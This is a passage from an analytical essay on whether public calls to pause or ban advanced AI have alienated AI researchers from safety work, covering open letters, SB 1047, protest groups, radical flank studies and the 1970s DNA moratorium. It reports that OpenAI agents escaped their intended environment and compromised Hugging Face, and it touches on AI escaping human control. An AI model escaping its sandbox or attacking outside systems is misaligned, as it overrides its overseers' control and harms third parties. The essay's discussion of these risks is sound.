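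The third prediction, that researchers would withdraw their help, has less support here. Ng said in the discussion that increasing work on AI safety and alignment would be more constructive than a blanket pause, and LeCun agreed. Ng also favoured transparency, auditing and more public funding for basic AI research. These statements were easy to make. Ng's examples of safety problems were toxic or false answers, and he thought that, for decades at least, an AI system could not plausibly escape human control. He could sincerely support safety research as he understood it and still advise a student against working on the problems that most worry the AI safety community.

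### Ethics researchers who objected to hype

The institute cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, in the first footnote of its letter. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the paper, objected within days. In a reply published by the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru founded, they accused the letter's organisers of spreading fear and exaggerating what AI could do. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracted people from the harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the supporters of the institute behind the letter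 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

These critics wanted to constrain AI companies in ways that an executive might find as unwelcome as a six-month pause. They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce, and they wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say in what gets built. They also agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media.

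The critics' reply shows that the quarrel was older than the letter. They said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a "longtermist" organisation, meaning one mainly concerned with the distant future. The letter therefore confirmed their opinion of the institute. It may still have done some damage, because the two sides wanted several of the same rules but spent that week arguing in public about motives. The institute answered in its FAQs that it was also concerned about present harms and had supported European legislation to deal with them.

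Ng ended his newsletter message by thanking Bender for her line-by-line analysis of the letter. The two disagreed sharply about regulation, which Bender wanted more of. The letter therefore brought together critics who would probably not have cooperated on anything else, but people with such different aims are unlikely to work together to punish safety researchers.

### Safety researchers who disliked the tactics

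Some people who fear AI also criticised the letter. Shulman, as described earlier, thought the pause would slow the leading American company and let others catch up. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky said he respected everyone who had signed but had not signed himself, because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system and lower the cap over time. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he thought governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

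On the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had posted long extracts under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter made the alienation objection, predicting that the article would fail, damage the safety community's credibility, and make it harder to work with people who sympathised with alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like most AI experts, put the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent. Others saw a possible benefit. One argued that if alarm became strong enough to produce regulation, angry AI developers would have to comply, although a few uneventful years might lead people to ignore the next warning.

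These critics were predicting how other people would react and had not turned against safety research themselves, so their disapproval is not an example of alienation. Their predictions also shifted as the article spread. One commenter, who said it had "blown up" far more than they expected, began to see a path to much more investment in alignment, based on the weak evidence that Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter.

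Katja Grace signed the pause letter. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she took seriously the concern that a short pause would narrow the leader's advantage and make the race faster afterwards, but she thought it would probably make a longer pause more likely. One of the hosts suggested that the safety community might have limited goodwill and should save it for a more dangerous moment. Grace thought using goodwill was more like making a bet, because campaigners would gain influence if they slowed AI and later events showed they had been right to worry.

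On this view, how much a call alienates researchers depends partly on what happens afterwards. By September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These developments would give a researcher who had thought the 2023 letter hysterical some reason to reconsider.

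### The statement that asked for no halt

In May 2023, about nine weeks after the pause letter appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained on the statement's page that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared those concerns.

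The statement was signed by people who hadn't signed the pause letter, most notably the leaders of the biggest companies. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI signed the statement.

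If the pause letter had made these executives hostile to the safety community, they could easily have refused to help one of its organisations publicise the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute also endorsed the new statement (AIwire, 2023), so its association with pause campaigners was clear. But signing did not commit the executives to anything, and those under pressure to accept a pause may also have been glad to support something milder, in which case their signatures are weak evidence of how much goodwill remained.

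Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter, but he left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had changed his mind about them mainly because of what language models could already do. The letter may not have influenced him, but it did not turn him against AI safety.

LeCun objected to this statement too, with essentially the same argument he had used against the pause. He argued that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist, and that it was premature to discuss how to make it safe. Twitter users were also sharing a meme, reproduced by AIwire, about the neglect of more immediate harms, which was much the same complaint the ethics researchers had made. Removing the request for a halt won over the company leaders but did little to satisfy people who objected to talk of extinction.

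### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, which was closer to what Barten had proposed five years earlier. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Public support was not a condition of Barten's halt, which would have depended only on the estimated risk.

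Bengio, Hinton and Russell all signed the 2025 statement urging a suspension of AGI development. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) counted dozens of professors and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has a long list of notable signatories, but it does not include the three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement. The total eventually passed 134,000, about four times as many as for the pause letter. Most signatories were members of the public, so the increase does not show a similar rise in support among AI researchers.

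The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another scientist who signed, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The vagueness probably helped attract researchers who would have refused a detailed treaty, and it makes it harder to treat their signatures as support for a halt.

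Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, cited this as a reason to oppose the statement. According to *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, he called it counterproductive and silly, and argued that people would not enjoy signing any version that specified how the prohibition would work. Scott Alexander was among the statement's defenders, who thought that a public consensus could motivate people to work out the details, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. His support is striking because he had written the fullest version of the alienation objection in 2022. It is not inconsistent, though, because he had objected to a hostile campaign against the companies, and this statement did not name any.

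Ball questioned whether the policy could work, but he did not threaten to stop cooperating. He later joined OpenAI and signed a 2026 letter by company staff about slowing AI development. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that LeCun was still angry in the autumn of 2025, but at Amodei. He called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building the same kind of system. Researchers can evidently resent warnings about AI even when nobody is asking them to stop.

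None of the researchers named here went from supporting safety research to opposing it because of a public call. But they are famous and have secure jobs and long-held opinions. A doctoral student who lost interest in alignment after reading the TIME article would have had no reason to announce it, and the damage Alexander feared would consist largely of such cases.

### Looking for the damage

Alexander listed four things that the safety community could lose because of a campaign: company safety teams, access to models, recruits and cooperation on shared policies. If the calls had done great harm, at least one of these should have visibly declined after March 2023.

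Companies did cut ethics and safety teams. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November, moving most of the staff to generative AI. The most serious case was OpenAI's "superalignment" team. OpenAI created it in July 2023, three months after LeCun and Ng's discussion, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He described a contest for resources inside the company and did not mention pause campaigners.

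A company that closed a team out of spite would probably not say so, and the pause letter was not the only possible cause of resentment. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman for a few days, and many people in the industry blamed effective altruists. Any influence that safety researchers lost at OpenAI in 2024 could be partly due to that episode. Many AI researchers probably saw it as a more vivid example of safety advocates threatening the industry than any open letter.

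The companies also gave some outsiders more access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US government's new AI Safety Institute test major models before and after release. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on such models in April 2023, within a month of the pause letter, and turned it into its own AI Safety Institute that November. Independent researchers did less well. In March 2024, hundreds of people signed an open letter asking companies to stop threatening good-faith safety testers with account suspensions or legal action. They complained that the companies' terms of use forbade much of this work. A company might forbid it to avoid embarrassment, whether or not anybody was campaigning for a pause.

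Cooperation on shared policies grew most clearly. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that outside experts would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, agreed to set limits for the most serious risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. This promise is a conditional halt, though it is voluntary and each company sets its own limits. The companies made it fourteen months after a call for a halt that had supposedly put this sort of cooperation in danger.

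The political climate later became less friendly to AI safety. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Standards and Innovation". The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Politicians, not AI researchers, were responsible for this change. Elections and competition with China contributed to it, and extinction warnings may have too.

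#### Recruits and research

The estimates of full-time safety staff mentioned at the start cover 2022 to 2025, almost exactly the period of the public calls. They imply that technical staff grew by roughly 26 per cent a year and non-technical staff by roughly 71 per cent. The calls could have caused this gap by attracting people to policy and putting researchers off, but governments also suddenly started hiring AI policy staff, which could also explain it.

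Published research on responsible AI also grew. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,278 papers at leading conferences in 2024, up 29 per cent from 992 in 2023. The category includes fairness and privacy as well as the problems that concern the AI safety community. The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose by about a quarter over the same period, so most of the increase in responsible AI papers may reflect the growth of the field.

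None of these figures can show whether the calls helped or harmed safety research, because the field would almost certainly have grown even if the calls had done it some harm. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and money and people poured into every part of AI over the next three years. Suppose that without the calls there would have been 800 technical safety researchers in 2025 instead of about 600. Then the calls reduced the field by 200 people, a quarter of the researchers it would otherwise have had, even though it doubled in size. If there would have been only 500 without the calls, then the calls added 100.

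The growth does rule out a collapse in safety research, so anyone who predicted in 2022 that a prominent call for a halt would make such research nearly impossible was wrong, at least about calls as unsuccessful as these. But the figures are too rough to show a loss of about 2 to 8 per cent of safety work, the range that mattered in the earlier calculations.

### The fight over SB 1047

Keeping quiet about a halt protects goodwill only if safety advocates' other requests cause less anger. One test of this was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's political arm. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable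 care and a catastrophe resulted. Companies that met these requirements could have continued to build AGI.

The reaction to the bill was at least as strong as the reaction to the pause letter, and many of the same people took part. LeCun and Ng opposed the bill, arguing that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, which was close to LeCun's argument against the pause. Bengio, Russell and Hinton supported it. The bill also drew opposition from people who had not been prominent in the earlier dispute. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection helped start the boom in deep learning, thought it was well meant but would harm universities and open-source developers. OpenAI told Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September.

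A bill that might become law threatens companies more than a letter that nobody has to obey, so it is not surprising that they fought harder against the bill, even though it was the milder proposal. A safety advocate who campaigns for binding rules should therefore expect to lose some goodwill even without mentioning a halt. For such an advocate, the earlier formula should count only the additional loss from calling for a halt. If calling for a halt would lose 4 per cent of safety work and supporting a bill like SB 1047 would lose 3 per cent, someone who already supports the bill prevents a loss of only 1 per cent by keeping quiet about the halt.

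The bill is an imperfect test because it came after the 2023 calls. Opponents often portrayed it as the work of "doomers", which was easy to do because the Center for AI Safety was involved. Researchers who had never heard of a pause letter might have read the same text more calmly.

The bill also did not turn the whole industry against its supporters. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged him to sign it.

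Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, the opposition was weaker, and Newsom signed it. So AI companies seem to distinguish between disclosing risks and being liable for them. An advocate who wants only disclosure therefore has more goodwill to lose by mentioning a halt. If asking for disclosure reduces safety work by 0.5 per cent and calling for a halt would still reduce it by 4 per cent, not mentioning a halt preserves 3.5 per cent of safety work. That was more than enough to make silence the better choice in the earlier example of a call with a 2 per cent chance of success.

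## Whether people tell safety researchers and pause campaigners apart

Barten proposed decoupling to protect safety researchers from the kind of association that opponents of SB 1047 exploited. Several groups now campaign for a halt, and some are much closer to safety research than others.

### How separate the campaigners are

When the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself to effective altruists, it was close to what Barten had proposed. He had founded it in Amsterdam in May 2021, and it had no outside funding. Its treasurer was an entrepreneur and its secretary worked in publishing. It aimed to reduce the risk of extinction by informing the public debate, and its first target was to increase the number of articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25 per cent by the end of March 2022. But it also claimed "significant overlap" with effective altruism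 and offered to cooperate wherever possible.

Funding has since brought the Observatory closer to the safety community. Barten, posting as Otto, wrote that it had received modest grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, and had enough left for about five months. The first two also fund alignment research. People willing to fund a campaign about AGI usually worry about it already, and many of them also support safety research, so a separate group may be unable to stay both independent and solvent. The Observatory also does some research. Pulse Augur's *Existential Risk Observatory seeks collaborators for AI threat model alignment research* summarises a call by Barten for people to work on how alignment and governance should vary with the threat.

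Most of the street protests have come from groups with weaker links to research. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a pause in advanced AI development until safety measures catch up. It organises petitions and peaceful demonstrations, and anyone can join its online forum. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore founded, is legally separate, though few people would guess that from the name. Stop AI goes further, demanding a permanent ban and using methods that include blocking entrances. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Wynd Kaufmyn, who locked OpenAI's doors during a protest, as the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

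ControlAI, a London group, mostly lobbies legislators. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at Conjecture, the company whose leaders accused quieter colleagues of lying. Conjecture did alignment research, so although ControlAI has a separate name, some of its people come from that field.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has combined safety research with campaigning. Its staff worked mainly on the theory of alignment for many years, then announced in January 2024 that they would put policy and public communication first. They now argue for an international halt because they no longer expect alignment research to succeed in time. The Future of Life Institute began funding AI safety research in 2015, with money from Elon Musk, and published the pause letter in 2023. AI researchers therefore have good reason to associate both institutes with safety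 research.

The calls for a halt that most AI researchers have heard came from the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky, who both have ties to safety research. The reactions since 2023 therefore mostly show what happens when pause campaigners and safety researchers are not separate. If those calls did only modest damage, a group with no ties to safety research should do less, provided it is no more provocative.

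#### The argument over Holly Elmore

People who know the groups well also disagree about the boundary between the two communities. Elmore was the effective altruist who called a start-up's co-founder a "sellout and traitor" in the episode described earlier. In his complaint, the co-founder described her as a prominent member of the effective altruism community, and other forum users argued about whether she was.

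One person replied that the community often treated "the PauseAI/StopAI people" as fringe and that Elmore frequently broke its norms of discussion. Another pointed out that she had organised effective altruists at Harvard, written one of the forum's most influential posts and chosen her career on effective altruist principles, first in wild animal welfare and then in AI. A third thought she had deliberately given up influence in the community because she found the community too constraining. Someone else observed that "prominent" could mean either well known or representative, and that Elmore was well known but not representative.

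None of them was clearly wrong. Elmore did not speak for effective altruists, but she had spent years among them, and one commenter thought she had only said what many people were feeling, so the co-founder was not simply confusing two groups. Even a regular user of the forum grouped PauseAI with Stop AI, though their methods differ greatly, so an AI engineer who has never read the forum is unlikely to make finer distinctions.

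### The radical flank effect

Campaigners who embarrass safety researchers might also help them by making them look reasonable in comparison, which is called a positive radical flank effect. Haines, who coined the term in 1984, studied the funding of American civil rights organisations in the 1960s and argued that the rise of more radical black groups led white donors to give more to moderate ones. Similarly, AI companies that would rather deal with safety researchers than with protesters could give the researchers more money. But the moderate civil rights groups may have gained donors for other reasons, and it is hard to tell from historical records.

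*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, each person read about an animal rights group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The experimenters varied the first group's demand (better farm conditions or an end to all use of animals) and, independently, its tactics. In the moderate-tactics condition, the group held marches and teach-ins; in the radical one, it blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat lorries, and some of its activists advocated violence. The second experiment used climate groups, and the radical activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

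People liked the moderate group a little more when the other group used radical tactics.

| Measure, for the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group radical | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Support, climate | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act, climate | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

This is probably because a group that holds peaceful demonstrations and lobbies legislators seems less extreme next to one that throws stones, so people identify with it more. The moderate group's gain is small. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, about four times what the moderate group gained.

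PauseAI makes a radical demand by moderate means, so the effect of radical demands is the more relevant result for a peaceful call to postpone AGI. In the animal rights experiment, making a radical demand cut a group's support from 4.46 to 2.53. Support for the moderate group hardly changed, averaging about 5.11 when the other group's demand was moderate and 5.15 when it was radical. If the conditions were roughly equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that change runs from a loss of 0.16 points to a gain of 0.23. Even the largest loss in that range is less than a tenth of the 1.93 points that the radical group lost.

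In the earlier notation, s would be below 0.1, the lowest spillover considered. This is the most encouraging evidence for Barten's proposal, but it comes from members of the public judging groups the experimenters invented.

#### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

A British study looked at real groups. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had the polling company YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in a scientific journal in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

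The 2.6-point rise overstates the effect of the protests, because the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and everyone heard about both. To get round this, the researchers compared changes in each person's awareness of Just Stop Oil with changes in their support for Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would explain a rise in support of about 0.02 (0.09 × 0.21). Average support rose by 0.06, so greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of the change.

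Even that third may not be entirely due to the protests, since following the news closely that week could have made someone both more aware of Just Stop Oil and more sympathetic to environmentalists. The researchers also acknowledge that asking about the two groups together may have sharpened the contrast. They found no sign that awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for climate policies. If anything, people who felt little connection with Friends of the Earth seemed to become slightly less supportive of those policies, though this trend was weak.

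#### Studies that found no benefit

The largest experiment had less favourable results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* assigned a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens to a control group or to read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions. They did not increase support for a moderate climate group.

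Smaller studies disagree about who gains or loses:

- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but only lost support themselves in an American one with 455.
- According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and his colleagues found that extreme protests made people think worse of the activists but not of the wider climate movement. They tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain.
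- *The activist's dilemma* (2020) describes six experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the movement that used it. In five of them, people also became less supportive of its central cause.

None of these results shows moderate groups losing support because of radical ones, but support for the cause itself sometimes falls. If AI researchers reacted like the French sample, they might think no worse of a safety organisation but care less about the dangers it studies. That would still hurt recruitment, because students who are less worried about AI have less reason to work on making it safe.

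#### Why AI researchers may react differently

These studies surveyed bystanders, not the people the protests targeted. AI researchers are more like the targets, such as the meat producers or the employees whose cars the climate activists pelted. Someone who has to push past a blockade to reach her office may not distinguish between the environmental groups that took part and those that didn't. AI companies can also do much more harm to safety researchers than a member of the public can do to Friends of the Earth.

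Safety researchers and pause campaigners may also be harder to tell apart than climate groups. Social Change Lab suggests that the effect may work best in large movements with clearly distinct factions, and Friends of the Earth was decades old when Just Stop Oil began. In AI, the same institute may fund research and demand a halt. Simpson and colleagues' participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes differences easier to notice. An AI researcher might receive a request from a safety researcher months after reading about a protest, and may by then remember only that both concerned AI risk.

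On the other hand, AI researchers know more about AI than most people know about climate groups. They may already have colleagues in safety research, and people can tell a colleague from a protester more easily than they can tell two unfamiliar organisations apart. Dasch and colleagues found in their American experiment that people sympathetic to the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. Researchers who already care about safety may therefore be the quickest to object to a blockade, but they are also likely to know who organised it.

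Simpson and colleagues also warn that opponents could cancel or even reverse the benefit by persuading people that the radical and moderate groups are really one group. Some opponents of AI regulation have been trying to do this.

### Critics who put everyone on one side

A 2023 essay on LessWrong tried to explain why two intelligent people, the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had responded so badly to warnings about AI. The essayist suspected that they saw public debate as having a single dial for progress, so that turning it down makes new houses, cheap energy and scientific discoveries all harder to get. Ideally, a society would encourage progress in everything, with a careful exception for technology that could kill everyone. But if the public can't manage exceptions, any warning about AI holds back progress in every field.

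Someone who thinks this way has little reason to separate safety researchers from pause campaigners. In their view, a researcher who says that an AI system might escape human control and a protester who wants the system banned are both working against AI development, whatever they intend.

The essayist saw some truth in the theory and compared AI with Covid, where people often argued about whether to do more or less instead of judging each measure separately. Policies on masks, surfaces and outdoor gatherings still became somewhat more sensible because some people kept insisting on the details. The essayist also proposed a bargain in which people worried about AI would support faster progress in other fields in return for a serious discussion of extinction. A safety researcher who also campaigns for new housing is harder to dismiss as an enemy of technology. According to the essayist, Cowen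 had supported some private technical work on reducing the risk of extinction, so even someone who fears that people will argue only about more or less may quietly help safety researchers.

A commenter doubted that Andreessen believed in the dial, because he had opposed new housing near his home, and suggested that his public positions helped him attract start-ups and investors. That would be worse for decoupling, because better labels and a separate name can help people who confuse the groups but not people who know the difference and find it useful to ignore it. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts and AI risk researchers are paid to be doomers, so he evidently knew that these were research jobs and used that fact against them.

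Politicians' allies have done something similar to what the companies did. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would suit it. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Sacks called the alarm over AI a political ploy and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated".

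These attacks show that some influential people don't distinguish safety researchers from pause campaigners, but pause campaigns seem to have caused little of this hostility. Andreessen objected to warnings of extinction, and Sacks to what he saw as a company's attempt to write its own rules. Both would probably have complained even if PauseAI had never existed, so safety researchers would gain little from these men by distancing themselves from it.

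### Threats and violence

Violence is a harder test of whether people tell the two groups apart, because it gives opponents of AI safety more to gain from linking them and everyone else a stronger reason to avoid anyone under suspicion. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its headquarters after a person once associated with Stop AI reportedly expressed interest in physically harming its employees, according to a New York Times report cited in Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026).

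On 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail hit the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors say he was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer and his parents say he was having a mental health crisis, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). A few days before the attack, someone had fired 13 shots through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". AFP found no demonstrable link between the two attacks.

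#### Whom people blamed

Two critics in the AFP story, The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, differed in whom they blamed. Dean Ball blamed the rhetoric of what he called the "pause/stop crowd". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter about fear of AI, blamed talk of extinction in general. Her accusation covers many safety researchers who have never asked for a halt, and would also cover Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

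Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a part. Experts cited in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) put some of the blame on the AI industry, arguing that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is bound to arrive and disrupt their lives. If the experts are right, campaigners who offer a peaceful way to slow AI down might prevent some violence, as PauseAI has claimed.

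#### How the pause groups responded

PauseAI condemned the attack and denied that the suspect was one of its activists. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) first called him a likely follower of the group, then added PauseAI's account. The group said he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no other involvement. Moderators had warned him about one message. After the attack they banned him and began deleting his messages, which is their usual practice, but stopped when they realised investigators might need the messages.

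Stop AI at first said that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody ever associated with it was involved in the attack on Sam Altman. Four days later it said the suspect had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him it would. The group also said it had removed its co-founders the previous year for provocative statements about violence, according to CNN's report *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* (Duffy, 2026).

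An open forum lets a campaign recruit people with no connection to AI, which is what Barten wanted, but it also lets in people the organisers know nothing about. Many readers probably saw the first headline and missed the correction. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN he feared that such attacks would make the whole AI safety movement look bad. He was counting his own group as part of that movement, as most campaigners naturally would, but this complicates decoupling.

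#### How people at the companies responded

Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, expected the opposite effect. He told CNN that violent outbursts have sometimes made the moderate parts of a movement more credible, and that AI's opponents were gaining visibility and leverage even as people condemned the fringe. His view agrees with the small gains that Simpson and colleagues found for moderate groups. But nobody in their experiments tried to link the moderates to the radicals, as some critics did within days of the attack on Altman.

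The reaction at OpenAI gives some evidence that insiders distinguish between critics of AI. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a newspaper that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and could have consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at the company, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" or telling them it was inappropriate to express their concerns. He later said he had a better opinion of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full. Wolfe is himself a safety researcher, so his defence of critics is little evidence of what colleagues who build more powerful systems think. But he was able to defend critics publicly while working for the company whose chief executive had just been attacked.

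After a man brought a firebomb to his house, Altman had the strongest personal reason to turn against people who warn of extinction. Yet he wrote in a blog post afterward that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and that not everything would go well. He did not dismiss the danger as fiction, though a chief executive may acknowledge it in public and still fund less safety work.

Companies may also start to separate safety researchers from pause campaigners for security reasons. Krištopaitytė reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (September 2026) that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activism. Anthropic also employs many safety researchers, so it evidently does not regard everyone worried about AI as a threat. But monitoring could discourage contact between the two groups. A safety researcher who advises PauseAI on a draft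 law might worry about how that would look to her employer's security team, even if the advice were public and the campaign peaceful.

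## When scientists themselves ask for a slowdown

Barten and Kokotajlo both imagined the call for postponement coming from people outside AI research. But scientists have sometimes asked for a halt to their own work, and in 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down the work they do. These cases help show whether researchers resent the request or the people who make it.

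### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan and telephoned to object. Berg asked other colleagues, found that nobody could rule out the danger, and put the experiment off. Two years later, researchers found a much easier way to join DNA from different species. At a conference that summer, biologists voted by a large majority to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, but only a narrow majority voted to make the letter public.

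The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for caution. The moratorium was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. This condition resembles Barten's but doesn't specify a number.

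Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the new technique, so they gave up at least as much as they asked of others. Biologists complained, but as far as anyone knows they all complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without strict rules. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any rules would become law. On the last evening, lawyers told the participants that they could be liable for accidents, which reportedly focused their attention.

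All but a few participants agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk increased. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The participants kept a ban on a few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous microbes. The most restrictive period had lasted about seven months.

Relations among biologists did suffer somewhat, but mostly afterwards. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the research at Harvard for several months, and members of Congress then proposed national laws. Some biologists blamed Berg's group for frightening the public, and Watson said he regretted signing. Other scientists thought the new rules too weak. But the 1974 call did not make biologists refuse to work on safety. The field grew quickly, the authorities relaxed the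 rules as experiments proved safe, and Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

This precedent is less encouraging for AI. The moratorium covered a small part of biology that no large industry depended on yet, and researchers could test within a few years whether the weakened bacteria were safe. A company that stopped training AI models could lose billions of dollars, and there is no agreed test for whether a much more capable system would be safe.

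### When virologists asked other virologists to stop

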